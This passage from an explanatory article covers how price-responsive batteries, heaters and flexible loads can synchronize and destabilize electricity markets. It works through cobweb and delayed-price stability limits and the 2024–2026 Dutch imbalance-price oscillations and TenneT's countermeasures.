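Differences between households don't necessarily prevent this. Hirth's more detailed simulation of a German neighbourhood included 50 homes with batteries, each following the cheapest plan for its own home. When prices didn't react, the correlation between two batteries' hourly charging and discharging averaged 0.88. The formula for the effective number of independent responders gives 1.1 for 50 such batteries.

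### A million patient buyers

Some occasional jobs that use electricity, such as a load of washing, can wait for a good price. *Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (Krause, Börries and Bornholdt, 2013) simulates a million agents with such jobs over ten million time steps. Each agent has a limit, the highest price it will accept, and buys one unit of power when the market price is at or below it. After an agent buys, its limit drops to a random lower level because its need has been met. In each step when it doesn't buy, its limit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of rising, to reflect a growing need. There are no deadlines, and an agent never has to accept more than the average price, so it can wait indefinitely.

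On average, 979 of the million agents bought in each step, but at the peaks about 100,000 bought at once, more than a hundred times as many. Waiting agents gradually accept higher prices, and the prices they will accept accumulate just below the lowest recent price. When the price then falls slightly lower, they all buy together. Prices were less than half the average in only 0.14% of steps, but 16% of all the electricity was sold in those steps, so demand during them was about 114 times its average level.

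In this model, demand at many prices could vary more than tenfold, depending on how recently a lower price had cleared the backlog. This makes it hard for a power company to calculate the right price from a demand curve. When Krause and colleagues cut the standard deviation of the price from a sixth of the average to a twentieth, the results were very similar, because agents that can wait will wait for small discounts as well as large ones.

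The hundredfold peaks are not a forecast for a real grid. Krause and colleagues left out all the demand that can't be postponed, and few households would wait indefinitely to do their laundry. The price also came from outside the model, so it didn't rise when 100,000 agents demanded power at once.

### Why the savings give no warning

Judged by the bills, Krause's and Han's systems both work very well. The agents in Krause's model paid an average of 0.65 per unit when the average price was 1. In Han's model, a household with a 40-kilowatt-hour battery cut its electricity costs to less than a quarter.

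A household's bill depends on the price and its own use, and in these models nobody's use affects the price. A household charging at 2.5 kilowatts therefore pays the same whether it is the only one charging or one of a million, and the last household to buy a battery saves as much as the first. A pilot with twenty homes would show the same savings per home as a national rollout, but without a noticeable peak. Whoever has to provide the cables and generation bears the extra cost of the peak.

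An owner who noticed the problem and charged at another time would pay more and reduce a peak of many megawatts by only 2 kilowatts.

Han and colleagues also found that the households' interests can conflict with the grid's. When prices changed more slowly, the batteries couldn't last through the expensive periods. Extreme peaks became less likely, but the households paid considerably more because they had to buy at high prices.

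### Water heaters in Atlanta

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory looked for synchronization and rebound in an occupied neighbourhood of 46 townhomes in Atlanta, all with the same model of water heater. The utility sent the homes a price that varied by hour, and a controller scheduled each heater to keep its cost down while providing enough hot water. *Synchronization and Rebound Effects in Residential Loads* (2024) found both effects in the water heaters but neither in the heating and air-conditioning systems. *The Empirical Effect of Fleet Optimization on Synchronization and Rebound Effects* (2023) found that 42 of the water heaters ran more alike when the controller was optimizing them than during an idle period.

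Tsybina, Lebakula and colleagues, in *Using Synchronization as an Indicator of Controllability in a Fleet of Water Heaters*, compared two weeks of price control in autumn 2022 with two earlier weeks without it. The evening peak moved later, as the utility intended, but the whole fleet's load fell by only 0.4 kilowatts in the first of the two target hours and 0.8 in the second, or at most about 17 watts per home. The average heater's load had risen by about 80 watts between the two periods, so the researchers had to subtract each period's average to see the drop.

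Tsybina and colleagues measured synchronization by how closely the heaters' on-off patterns matched. The patterns matched most closely during and after the morning and evening peaks, both with and without price control. Some of this was probably because people tend to shower at similar times. Across 1,436 hours of price control, the heaters' load tended to be higher when their patterns were more alike, with a correlation of about 0.47 in magnitude. They note that a third factor could also explain this. The price should have produced a dip at 7 a.m. and a rebound at 8 a.m., but neither appeared.

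The rebound was small, but it fits the explanation from unmet need. *Structural Differences between Morning and Evening Peak in Optimized Water Heaters* (2024), by the same group, found that some heaters rebounded strongly and others hardly at all, depending on how much water the household used. If nobody runs a tap during the expensive hours, the tank stays hot and doesn't need reheating afterward. In the simulated neighbourhoods every room warms up and every battery drains, but in Atlanta only some of the tanks cooled down. The fleet was too small and the periods too short for a firm estimate, and a stronger price signal might have produced a bigger effect. Still, identical heaters under one controller should be fairly easy to synchronize, and their rebound was far smaller than the peaks in the models.

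### What the size of the peak depends on

Part of the difference between the models comes from how often the devices normally run. Air conditioners that are on half the time can at most double their average load, even if they all run at once. The households in Han's model can reach five times their average. Krause's agents normally buy about once in a thousand steps, so in principle their demand could rise a thousandfold. When Krause and colleagues made them buy once in a hundred steps, the highest peaks were a little under the limit of a hundred times the average.

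For jobs that can wait, the backlog is easy to calculate. Suppose households load 100 dishwashers every hour, each of which runs for an hour, so about 100 are normally running. Then the price goes up for H hours, and everyone who can wait does. A dishwasher loaded some time before the price falls is still waiting if its owner's patience D is longer than that time. Adding these up over the whole expensive period gives

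backlog = s × 100 × average of min(D, H)

where s is the share of households that respond to the price, and min(D, H) is the smaller of the owner's patience and the length of the expensive period. The backlog all starts in the first cheap hour. If every household responds, its size is:

| Length of high price | No deadlines | Everyone waits up to 6 hours | Patience spread evenly from 0 to 12 hours |
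|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 300 | 300 | 263 |
| 6 hours | 600 | 600 | 450 |
| 12 hours | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |
| 24 hours | 2,400 | 600 | 600 |

A longer expensive period therefore adds to the backlog only until people's patience runs out. Storage has a similar limit. A 10-kilowatt-hour battery can supply an average house in Han's model for 20 hours. After that the battery is empty, so the house has to buy power at any price, and the energy needed to recharge the battery stops growing.

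The backlog grows in proportion to the share of households that respond, but a new record peak may appear only above some threshold, because the grid usually has spare capacity in the cheap hours. In Hirth's study of a German neighbourhood, where prices didn't react to demand, a new record appeared once 15–20% of households had a battery. In the simulations by Hein and colleagues, each additional 30 percentage points of homes with a price-optimized heat pump raised the peak by about 110% of the transformer's rating, twelve times as much as without price optimization.

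Hirth calculates that if prices don't react, the new peak equals the ordinary load in the cheapest hour plus the combined charging power of all the batteries, so storage capacity affects only how long the peak lasts. An 8-kilowatt-hour battery that charges at 4 kilowatts fills up in 2.2 hours, so in his simulation the highest four-hour average rose much less than the highest single hour. The difference matters because transformers can tolerate a short overload. In Han's model, increasing battery capacity above the threshold size makes peaks rarer but larger, as households buy their electricity in fewer hours.

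Variety in deadlines helps most when the expensive period is about as long as people will typically wait. In the table, it cuts the backlog from 600 to 450 after six hours but makes no difference after twelve. It also helps only if devices stop waiting at different times. If every owner wants clean dishes by seven in the morning, the machines will all start shortly before then, even if power is still expensive.

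The field experiment in *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018) shows how much this variety can reduce the rebound. Researchers throttled the heat pumps in a group of houses and then released them all at noon, and the rebound peaked at 64.8 kilowatts. In another run, they released each house when it reached its own limit, based on how long it could go with reduced heating at that outdoor temperature. These limits varied widely, and the rebound stayed below 32.6 kilowatts.

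## What happens when the price is recalculated from the response

A supplier that recalculates its price from demand can steady the market or make it swing. A market with just two rules is enough to show what determines which happens.

### Loop gain

Suppose a supplier sets each hour's price at b times the use in the previous hour, and customers then use 100 − e × price. Here b is how steeply the cost of supply rises with use, and e is how many units of use customers drop when the price goes up by one. (So e is like elasticity, but in units instead of percentages.)

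Use stays the same from hour to hour at only one level, 100/(1 + b·e). If use is one unit above that level, the next price is b too high, which pushes the next hour's use b·e units below the level. Each deviation is therefore −b·e times the one before, so an hour of too little use follows an hour of too much. The size of the multiplier, b·e, is the loop gain. Swings die out if it is below 1, stay the same size if it is exactly 1, and grow if it is above 1.

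The table starts two markets at a use of 50, both with b = 1.

| Hour | Use when e = 0.5 | Use when e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 75 | 40 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 52 |
| 3 | 68.8 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 54.9 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 34.1 |
| 6 | 66.4 | 59.0 |
| 7 | 66.8 | 29.2 |
| 8 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Balanced level | 66.7 | 45.5 |

The market with e = 0.5 starts 17 units from balance and is within a tenth of a unit after eight hours. The one with e = 1.2 starts less than 5 units away, but its swings grow by 20% every hour. In the thirteenth hour the formula gives a negative number, so use is zero. The next price is also zero, so all the agents come back and use is 100. That makes the next price 100, all the agents leave again, and use alternates between 0 and 100 from then on.

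Automation can move a market from one column to the other. Suppose e is 0.5 while people make all the decisions, and then a fifth of the customers buy automated responders that react eight times as strongly. The average becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2. The factor of eight is invented, but there is evidence that automation increases the response. Michael Giberson's summary of a study by Hunt Allcott says that households on real-time prices responded only slightly to price, and that energy management technology could increase their elasticity significantly.

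A steeper supply curve also raises the loop gain. If only expensive power stations are left to start on a cold evening, b might rise from 1 to 2.5. The customers with e = 0.5 then have a loop gain of 1.25, although they respond exactly as they did in spring.

### Late farmers and late customers

Economists have called this mechanism the cobweb model since the 1930s, because the path between the supply and demand curves looks like a cobweb on a graph. Their standard example is pig farming. When pork is expensive, farmers breed more pigs, but by the time the pigs are ready for market, there are too many and the price falls. The farmers then breed fewer, and the next year pork is expensive again.

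Farmers have to decide how much to produce before they know the price, whereas an operator that recalculates the electricity price has to set it before knowing how much customers will use. This reverses the condition for stability. The pork market settles if farmers react to price less strongly than shoppers do, while the electricity market settles if customers react less strongly than generators do. In the example, raising the price by one unit removes e units of demand and adds 1/b units of supply, so the ratio of the customers' reaction to the generators' is be.

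### Supply and demand curves of almost any shape

Real supply and demand curves are not straight lines. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2012), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, worked out what happens with much more general ones. In their basic model, the grid operator assumes that demand in the next period will equal demand in the last one. It calculates what the last unit of that demand would cost to generate, and announces this as the price. Customers then use power until one more unit would be worth less to them than it costs. They submit no bids, so the operator only finds out how they react by watching what they use. The price update is

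λ(t + 1) = c′(d(λ(t)))

where λ(t) is the price in period t, d(λ) is the amount customers use at that price, and c′ is the cost of generating one more unit.

When the supply and demand lines are curved, the strength of the reaction depends on the price. Roozbehani and colleagues therefore divide the elasticity of demand by the elasticity of supply at every possible price and call the largest result the maximal relative price elasticity, θ. At the balanced price, the ratio of elasticities equals the loop gain because supply and demand are equal there. They prove that if θ is below 1, the market settles from any starting price.

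The proof tracks the gap between supply and demand at the current price. The operator sets each new price so that generators will supply what customers used in the last period. The old gap therefore equals the amount by which generators change their output in response to the new price, and the new gap equals the amount by which customers change their use. If customers always react less than generators do, the gap keeps shrinking until it disappears.

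In practice, demand also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with price, such as the weather. Each disturbance sets off a swing, and a new one arrives before the last has died out. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the average change in supply from one period to the next, measured roughly as a percentage, is at most

C / (1 − θ)

where C depends only on the size of the disturbances. The limit is 2C when θ is 0.5 and 10C when θ is 0.9. The formula comes from adding up echoes. A disturbance of size 1 causes a deviation of up to θ in the next period, then θ², then θ³, and the whole series adds up to 1/(1 − θ). So a market can become much more volatile well before it becomes unstable.

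The paper's simulations cover 24 hours, with a new price every five minutes and an average demand of about 4 gigawatts. In one simulation, the part of demand that didn't respond to price was 7.5% of its usual size, and prices were 51 times as volatile as in a market where no customers responded. On the curves used there, the loop gain at the balanced price is above 1 all day. In another simulation, the part that didn't respond was 70% of its usual size and the supply curve was less steep. Demand was 2.3 times as volatile as without real-time pricing. In a third set of runs, volatility rose steadily as more of the demand responded to price.

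### What θ can and can't tell an operator

The market is always stable when θ is below 1, but it can also be stable when θ is above 1. Roozbehani and colleagues give an example in which customers use a fixed amount u plus an amount that depends on the price. When u is 0.3 or 0.5, the market is stable even though θ is 2.

This is because θ comes from the worst price, which may be far from any price the market normally reaches. In this example, the ratio of elasticities approaches 2 only when power is almost free and the fixed amount is a tiny part of total use. At the balanced price, the ratio is 0.86 when u is 0.3 and 0.46 when u is 0.5. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that these markets are stable using a family of modified elasticities, which weigh high and low prices differently. The proof applies if at least one member of the family stays below 1 at every price. When u is 0.25, the best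 version they tried comes to exactly 1, and their simulations don't settle when u is smaller.

The volatility formula also gives an upper limit, and a market's actual volatility may stay well below it. In the straight-line example with purely random disturbances, raising the loop gain from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the typical change from one period to the next by 2.2 and the limit by five. Deviations reach the limit only if the disturbances alternate in step with the swings.

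An operator could also forecast demand using more than the last value. Roozbehani and colleagues tested forecasts that combine several past values in fixed proportions. In the straight-line example, averaging the last two hours makes swings die out for any loop gain below 2, because the high hour and the low hour partly cancel. With curved supply and demand, a forecast could bring the market back after a small disturbance when θ was up to about 3. But once θ was above 1.05, none of the forecasts they simulated could bring it back from every starting price, so a large enough shock could still start the swings again.

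The model's biggest simplification is that customers have no memory, so no backlog of postponed demand builds up while power is expensive. The model also leaves out limits on power lines and generators.

Roozbehani and colleagues doubt that users will learn to stabilize the market on their own. A device that can adjust instantly loses nothing when the price fluctuates, so its owner has no reason to make it respond less. A battery owner even gains from volatility by buying electricity when the price is low and selling it when the price is high.

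### Acting on old prices

In the cobweb, customers choose their whole use afresh each time they see a price. Many responders instead correct what they are already doing. Suppose use is above its target by an excess x, and in each period the responders together cut their use by k times the excess they can see. If the price they see reflects the excess of d periods ago, then

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k x(t − d)

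The publication delay d is the time, in periods, between a measurement of the system and the moment responders see the price based on it. With no delay, the excess in the next period is 1 − k times the present excess. A k of 1 removes the excess exactly, and a k of 1.5 overshoots by half of it. If k is above 2, the overshoot is larger than the original excess. This is the same limit as in the cobweb, because the loop gain is k − 1 when k is above 1.

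Now let the price be one period old and keep k at 1, which worked perfectly when the price was current. Use has been 10 megawatts too high for a while, so the responders cut 10 and remove the excess. But the next price still reflects the old excess, so they cut another 10, and use is now 10 megawatts too low. The price after that reflects the period with no excess, so they change nothing for a period, and then they start adding. The excess goes 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and repeats every six periods without settling.

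For any delay d, the swings die out only if

k < 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

The limit is the value of k at which a swing neither grows nor shrinks. Substituting z^t for x(t) gives z^(d+1) − z^d + k = 0. A swing of constant size requires a solution z with an absolute value of 1, and the formula gives the smallest positive k that allows this. At that k, a full swing takes 4d + 2 periods. The last column of the table gives the largest k for which responders can remove a steady excess without overshooting.

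| Delay in periods | Swings die out if k is below | Length of a full swing at the limit, in periods | No overshoot if k is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 50 | 0.03 |

In a shower with a long pipe, turning the tap takes a few seconds to change the water temperature. If the water is cold and you keep turning the tap towards hot while you wait, scalding water is already on its way by the time the first hot water arrives. You can avoid this by turning the tap a little at a time. The longer the pipe, the smaller each turn has to be, because you will make more of them before you feel the result of the first.

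With five-minute periods, a delay of 12 is one hour. Responders whose price is an hour old must correct less than 13% of the excess in each period, or the swings will grow. The limit applies to all the responders combined, so a market's k rises with the number of devices in it. If 100 megawatts of batteries give a k of 0.4, then 200 megawatts of the same batteries following the same rule give 0.8. A k of 0.8 is stable with a delay of one period but unstable with a delay of two. Batteries that follow the live imbalance price in the Netherlands and Belgium are the closest thing to a field test.

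A delay lowers the limit when responders keep adding to a correction before they have seen its effect. It does not lower the limit if customers choose their use afresh each period. If the price then reflects use from two periods ago instead of one, each deviation is −be times the one two periods earlier, so the market still settles as long as be is below 1, but takes twice as long.

### Computer queues and network routes

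Computer scientists found the same problem in a setting without prices. *How Useful is Old Information?*, by Mitzenmacher, models a group of servers with a bulletin board that lists how many jobs are waiting at each one. New jobs arrive at random and use the board to choose a queue. If the board is always up to date, joining the shortest queue works very well. Mitzenmacher asked what happens if the board is updated only every T seconds.

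In simulations of 100 servers running at 90% of capacity, joining the queue with the shortest posted length soon became worse than picking a server at random, even when T, the time between updates, was very small. Mitzenmacher calls the cause "herd behavior". Suppose the average job takes a second and the board listing queue lengths is updated once a second, so about 90 jobs arrive between updates. If the board lists ten servers as idle, all 90 jobs go to those ten. Each gets about nine jobs, which take it about nine seconds to finish, while other servers run out of work. Mitzenmacher compares this to a supermarket announcing a new checkout, which often soon has the longest queue. The same thing happened in a working system called TranSend, whose developers saw queue lengths oscillate rapidly when they updated the load information periodically.

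Using less of the information gave better results. Over a wide range of T, picking two servers at random and joining the one with the shorter posted queue beat both joining the shortest posted queue overall and picking the best of three random servers. When the posted queue lengths were old enough, choosing a server purely at random was better still.

Mitzenmacher also varied how the information aged. In one version, every job received queue information that was exactly T seconds old, and the results were about as bad as with periodic updates. In another, the age was random for each job and averaged T seconds, and every strategy that used the board did far better. Jobs that arrived together received different information, so they chose differently. Some also received nearly current information, which helped too. A price broadcast is like the first version because every responder receives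 a price of the same age.

Another approach was to let each job add itself to the board as soon as it chose a server, although the board still recorded finished jobs only at the periodic updates. At long update intervals this did better than choosing between two random servers, and the TranSend developers had used essentially this method to stop herding in their system. The method needs a central board that every arriving job can write to. A posted price has no equivalent, because chargers don't report their planned use before they switch on.

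In *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, Fischer and Vöcking (2005) studied traffic choosing between routes through a network, with a periodically updated bulletin board that lists the delay on each link. From time to time, each user looks at another route and may switch to it. If users always switch to the route that looks faster, traffic oscillates. For example, if one of two identical roads has slightly less traffic when the board is updated, everyone who reconsiders before the next update chooses that road, so by then it is the busier one. More frequent updates make the swings smaller, because fewer users reconsider between updates, but don't eliminate them.

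The oscillation disappears if users switch routes with a probability that is small when the advantage of switching is small. Traffic then settles at a point where nobody can save time by changing route, provided that the updates aren't too far apart. According to Fischer and Vöcking, the difficulty of avoiding oscillation depends on the age of the information and how steeply the delay on a route rises with its traffic. Fischer (2007) states in *Dynamic Selfish Routing* that, for this kind of switching, the rate at which users switch has to fall in inverse proportion to both the steepness and the time between updates.

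The formula for delayed prices comes from a different model but leads to nearly the same rule. When the delay d is large, the limit on k is close to π/(2d + 1), where k is the product of how steeply the price rises with use and how strongly the responders react to the price. Doubling either the slope of the price or the delay therefore roughly halves how strongly the responders can safely react.

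### The case for real-time prices

Many economists nevertheless want customers to pay real-time prices. Borenstein (2009), in *Electricity Pricing that Reflects Its Real-Time Cost*, explains that if the retail price doesn't follow the cost of production, the system has to hold a lot of capacity that hardly ever runs. Customers who can't see the price also can't restrain sellers who push it up. During the California electricity crisis of 2000, a real shortage and the market power of a few sellers drove prices extremely high. He writes that virtually all economists agree the crisis was worse because demand couldn't respond. Roozbehani and colleagues acknowledge this literature and cite the economist William Hogan, who told US regulators in 2010 that real-time pricing should be a priority for demand response.

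In Borenstein's simulations, the gains from real-time pricing are many times the cost of introducing it. They are still modest, because power stations built only for peaks are cheap to keep idle. They amount to 5% or less of the energy bill, which is only about half of the total electricity bill. Borenstein (2005), in *The Long-Run Efficiency of Real-Time Electricity Pricing*, found that the gains are likely to be significant even if demand has very little elasticity, and that time-of-use tariffs would capture a very small share of them.

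These results are compatible with the theory of instability. Borenstein compares markets that have already settled, with and without real-time prices, while the cobweb model is about whether a market will settle at all. The disagreement is about elasticity. Economists favor more of it because it shortens shortages and weakens market power, but in the feedback model it raises the loop gain.

The danger is small at the elasticities economists have usually assumed. One of Borenstein's studies of large customers uses a short-run elasticity of 0.1, meaning that a 10% higher price reduces use by 1%. The loop gain is then above 1 only if a 1% increase in demand raises the price by more than 10%, which is possible when the last power stations are starting up but not on an ordinary day. A fleet of batteries could have a much higher elasticity.

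Borenstein also found that about half of the possible gain could come from putting a third of demand on real-time prices. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that volatility is likely to increase much only when a large portion of the population is on such prices. In the straight-line example, if e would be 1.2 with everyone taking part, it is 0.4 with a third taking part, provided that they respond like the average customer. Stopping at a third would then keep much of the benefit and avoid the instability. But customers with batteries and flexible chargers have the most to gain from real-time prices, and a third made up mostly of them could respond more strongly than everybody else combined.

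Customers' main worry about real-time prices has been their bills. Using four years of records from 1,142 large customers in Northern California, Borenstein calculated that monthly bills would vary nearly five times as much under real-time prices as under their time-of-use tariff. Buying the expected amount of power in advance removed about 90% of the extra variation. It does not reduce the loop gain, however, because customers still pay or save the real-time price on any difference between what they use and what they bought, so they have the same reason to respond.

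### Customers who wait and prices that move gradually

Later theorists changed the assumptions that Roozbehani and colleagues had made. Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues (2016), in *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models and* *Real-Time Pricing*, gave customers a memory. Their customers can postpone use, but a backlog is unpleasant, and increasingly so as it grows. They use more than planned when the price has just fallen and less when it has just risen. Prices settle if and only if

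α / β < 1/2

where α is how quickly the cost of generation rises with output and β is how quickly the unpleasantness rises with the backlog. In simulations, prices settled with a ratio of 0.48 but not with 0.51.

The limit is a half because these customers react to changes in price. When the price alternates between 5 above its normal level and 5 below it, each change is 10, so they react twice as strongly as customers who respond to the level. Waiting therefore makes this market easier to destabilize.

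Zhou and colleagues then added a cost for using more or less than planned, which widened the stable range and made prices settle faster. With a ratio of 0.51, a cost one-hundredth the size of β was just enough to reach the edge of the stable range, and any larger cost stabilized the market. The assumed behavior is questionable, however, because the derivation has customers expect the next price to equal the current one, and customers who believed that would have no reason to wait. It is safer to read the model as showing the consequence of a plausible habit than as describing the best way to buy electricity.

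Other researchers changed how the price is set instead. In *A unifying energy-based approach to stability of power grids with market dynamics* (2016), the local price rises while demand plus the power flowing out exceeds supply plus the power flowing in, and falls when the reverse is true, rather than jumping to a new value based on the last period's demand. The model combines this rule with the physics of the grid, where a shortage of power slows the generators and lowers the frequency of the current. *Stabilization of structure-preserving power networks with market dynamics* (2016) shows that when such a system is in balance, the frequency is exactly at its intended value, and production and use are divided in the way that is best for everyone as a whole.

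The instability comes from a particular way of setting the price, which real-time pricing doesn't require. The stable designs let prices and power adjust continuously, and participants respond to current conditions. But if the operator recalculates the price every five minutes from old measurements, the limits on delayed corrections apply again.

Some volatility may also be worth having. Roozbehani and colleagues discuss a model by Cho and Meyn in which the operator knows everything about producers and customers, and supply meets demand without delay. Prices in the model are still volatile because power stations can't change their output instantly, and these volatile prices are efficient. When wind and solar output varies a lot, strong responses from customers may be useful even if they make demand less steady.

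*Efficiency-Risk Tradeoffs in Dynamic Oligopoly Markets* (2012) models users who have flexible jobs with different deadlines, and the spikes in total demand would not occur without these deadlines. The pricing rule affects how users schedule their jobs, so by choosing the rule the operator also chooses how much efficiency to give up for a lower risk of extreme spikes.

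## Batteries following the live imbalance price in the Netherlands and Belgium

Grid operators in the Netherlands and Belgium publish the imbalance price within minutes and let companies respond to it. For years this helped keep both grids in balance at low cost. By 2024, so much fast equipment was following the Dutch price that supply swung by about a gigawatt within minutes, much as the theory of delayed prices predicts.

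### Getting paid to leave the schedule

The imbalance price applies to each company's deviations from its schedule in every quarter-hour. When the Netherlands as a whole is short of power, the grid operator TenneT calls on reserves, which are power stations, batteries and other equipment whose owners have offered to supply extra power at a stated price. According to its *Balancing markets*, the highest bid TenneT activates normally sets the imbalance price. A company pays this price for deviations that worsened the shortage and receives it for deviations that reduced the shortage.

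If the highest activated bid is €300 per megawatt-hour, a wind farm that delivered 10 megawatt-hours less than scheduled pays €3,000, and a battery owner who delivered 10 megawatt-hours more than scheduled receives €3,000. If the battery owner's energy cost €80 per megawatt-hour, the owner makes €2,200. When there is too much power, the price is low or negative, and the owner can profit by charging.

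TenneT calls this passive balancing. The battery owner doesn't need a reserve contract or a technical test, and can stop at any time. TenneT has to activate less of its own reserve because the battery has already covered some of the shortage. In its *Codebesluit transparantie dubbele prijsstelling onbalansverrekening*, the Dutch regulator ACM calls passive balancing an important part of the country's balancing market and notes that European rules allow countries to encourage it.

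Companies can help balance the grid only if they know whether it has too much or too little power. TenneT's *Balance delta* web page shows how much reserve TenneT has activated and at what prices, minute by minute for the past half hour. Until December 2024, the figures were about two minutes old when they appeared. They don't guarantee what anyone will be paid, because the final price depends on everything that happens before the quarter-hour ends. A company that responds to a shortage in the fourth minute is betting that the grid will be short of power over the quarter-hour as a whole.

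### One quarter-hour, minute by minute

Suppose a power station fails at the start of a quarter-hour and leaves the country 200 megawatts short. Batteries with a combined power of 500 megawatts discharge at full power when the published price is high and charge at full power when it is low. The published price is two minutes old.

| Minutes | Published price | Batteries | Surplus or shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
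| 0–1 | Normal | Idle | 200 MW short |
| 2–3 | High | Discharge 500 MW | 300 MW surplus |
| 4–5 | Low | Charge 500 MW | 700 MW short |
| 6–7 | High | Discharge 500 MW | 300 MW surplus |
| 8–9 | Low | Charge 500 MW | 700 MW short |

In minute 2, the batteries react to the shortage and end it, but they deliver 300 megawatts too much. The price they receive in minute 3 still dates from before they started, so they keep delivering power. In minute 4, the published price reflects the surplus and they all switch to charging, which causes a much larger shortage than the broken power station did. From then on, the balance swings by a gigawatt every two minutes, though the original shortage was only 200 megawatts.

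TenneT's reserves can make this worse because they take about five minutes to reach full power. Reserves it calls on during a shortage may still be ramping up after the batteries have turned the shortage into a surplus.

If the pattern continues to the end, the average shortage over the whole quarter-hour is 167 megawatts, slightly less than the 200 there would have been without any batteries. The batteries will have discharged for seven minutes and charged for six, so on balance they will have supplied energy during a shortage. If the operator pays everyone a single price for the quarter-hour, as in Belgium, it pays the batteries for reducing the average shortage.

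Dutch rules are stricter. If TenneT activates reserves in both directions and the activation goes up and down during a quarter-hour, it declares "regulation state 2" and uses two prices. Companies with a surplus then receive the low price and companies with a shortage pay the high one, so a company usually does best if it has kept to its schedule. But nobody knows state 2 will apply until the activation has reversed.

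Following only the latest minute's price is a crude rule because the payment depends on all fifteen minutes. A more careful controller would estimate the final price and how other companies will respond, but it would have to do this without knowing their plans.

### The Dutch oscillations

Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a rule change that the Dutch grid operators proposed in March 2025, documents a morning when the national balance swung by 1 gigawatt between 8 and 10 a.m. Over the same two hours, meters showed four large grid users switching on and off very rapidly. The operators considered the weather an unlikely cause because the four switched at the same time.

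The typical gap between the balance in each minute and the average for its quarter-hour rose from around 40 megawatts in November and December 2023 to around 60 in July and August 2024. On the worst days, regulation state 2 applied to about 75% of quarter-hours.

Batteries weren't the only cause. TenneT saw the fast switching mainly when there was too much power and the price for reducing output was low. Wind and solar parks can shut off within moments at such a price, and two trade associations, Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, wrote that many renewable generators as well as batteries had recently taken up passive balancing. They put the problematic swings at 1 to 1.5 gigawatts within a few minutes. They accepted that the oscillations were harmful, but said it wasn't clear which companies were causing them.

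Swings this large spread beyond one country because the grids of continental Europe share one frequency. Lips and Lens (2025), in *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*, quote a TenneT notice of November 2024 that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent". They report that TenneT responded by increasing the publication delay from two minutes to five, enlarging its reserves, starting to redesign the controller that activates them, and seeking to cap how fast equipment may change its output, at 20% of its capacity per minute. The longer delay took effect as a temporary measure at 9 a.m. on 3 December 2024.

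The ramp limit never became a rule. TenneT had asked companies several times to observe it voluntarily, and some replied that they wouldn't until it was in the grid code, because their competitors might not comply.

The March 2025 proposal would have made the limit of 20% of full power per minute compulsory for anyone responding to the published data, and units larger than 500 megawatts would have been capped at 100 megawatts per minute. A battery that can reach full power in seconds would have had to take five minutes. TenneT chose 20% because it is the minimum speed it requires of its own reserves, so passive balancing would no longer respond faster than those reserves.

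The trade associations objected that the limit would become inadequate as more equipment responded. With 5 gigawatts responding, 20% per minute is already a gigawatt per minute. They also doubted that anyone could enforce the limit, because it applied only to responses to the published data. A company could still move quickly to correct an error in its own portfolio, and an outside observer could not tell the two apart.

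The operators withdrew the proposal in January 2026 because of problems with enforcement. According to Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026), ACM couldn't see how the operators would check whether a unit was responding to the published data. The operators promised a broader proposal later in 2026, with more attention to enforcement.

### Did the longer delay work?

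In February 2025, ten weeks after the change, TenneT told market participants that the situation had improved somewhat, but that the swings were still too large to manage well. According to a later account by the energy company Spectral, however, regulation state 2 was as common with a five-minute delay as with a two-minute one. TenneT eventually reversed the change and began adjusting its controller instead.

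These two reports don't necessarily conflict. Regulation state 2 applies when TenneT had to regulate both up and down within a quarter-hour, so the swings could shrink without state 2 becoming rarer. The comparison is also rough, because new companies were still joining and TenneT had connected to PICASSO, a European platform for sharing reserves, which affected the prices.

The frequency of the continental grid improved in 2025. ENTSO-E's *ALFC report 2025* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, counts 13,922 minutes outside the normal range that year, against a limit of 15,000. The totals for the two previous years were close to the limit. But dozens of countries affect this figure, so it can't show how much the Dutch measures contributed. In February 2026, ACM (2026) also approved rules that let TenneT decide each day how much reserve it needs. The stated reason was the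 growth of weather-dependent generation, not the oscillations.

Theory gives reason to doubt that a longer delay helps. Under the formula for delayed prices, with one-minute periods, responders can safely correct up to 62% of the visible imbalance per minute when the data is two minutes old, but only 28% when it is five minutes old. The longer delay therefore helps only if it discourages more than half of the response. TenneT was counting on an effect like this, since its stated purpose was to make the result of responding less certain. In the worked example, the batteries ignore this uncertainty, and a five-minute delay leaves the swings just as large but makes each one last five minutes instead of two.

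### A game between two batteries

Lips and Lens reach a similar conclusion by looking at what companies would choose. They simulate a power station failure that leaves the grid 200 megawatts short at the start of a quarter-hour. Two companies can each respond with 150 megawatts. If one responds, the shortage shrinks to 50 megawatts and that company earns g. If both respond, they create a surplus of 100 megawatts and each loses l. A company that doesn't respond earns nothing, whatever the other does.

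| | Company 2 stays out | Company 2 responds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 stays out** | 0 for both | Company 2 gains g |
| **Company 1 responds** | Company 1 gains g | Both lose l |

Two flatmates have the same problem when each notices on the way home that the milk has run out. One carton is useful, but if they both buy one, the second goes sour.

The game has two solutions in which one company always responds and the other never does. In both, neither company would gain by changing its strategy, and the grid never overshoots. But if the companies are identical and can't communicate, they have no way to decide which of them should stay out.

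The third solution treats them alike, and each responds at random with probability p. For this to be stable, responding has to be worth exactly as much on average as staying out. The other company stays out with probability 1 − p, which brings a gain of g, and responds with probability p, which brings a loss of l. So

(1 − p) × g − p × l = 0, which gives p = g / (g + l)

The grid overshoots when both companies respond, which happens with probability p². If the loss equals the gain, p is a half and the grid overshoots a quarter of the time. If the loss is smaller, the grid overshoots more often.

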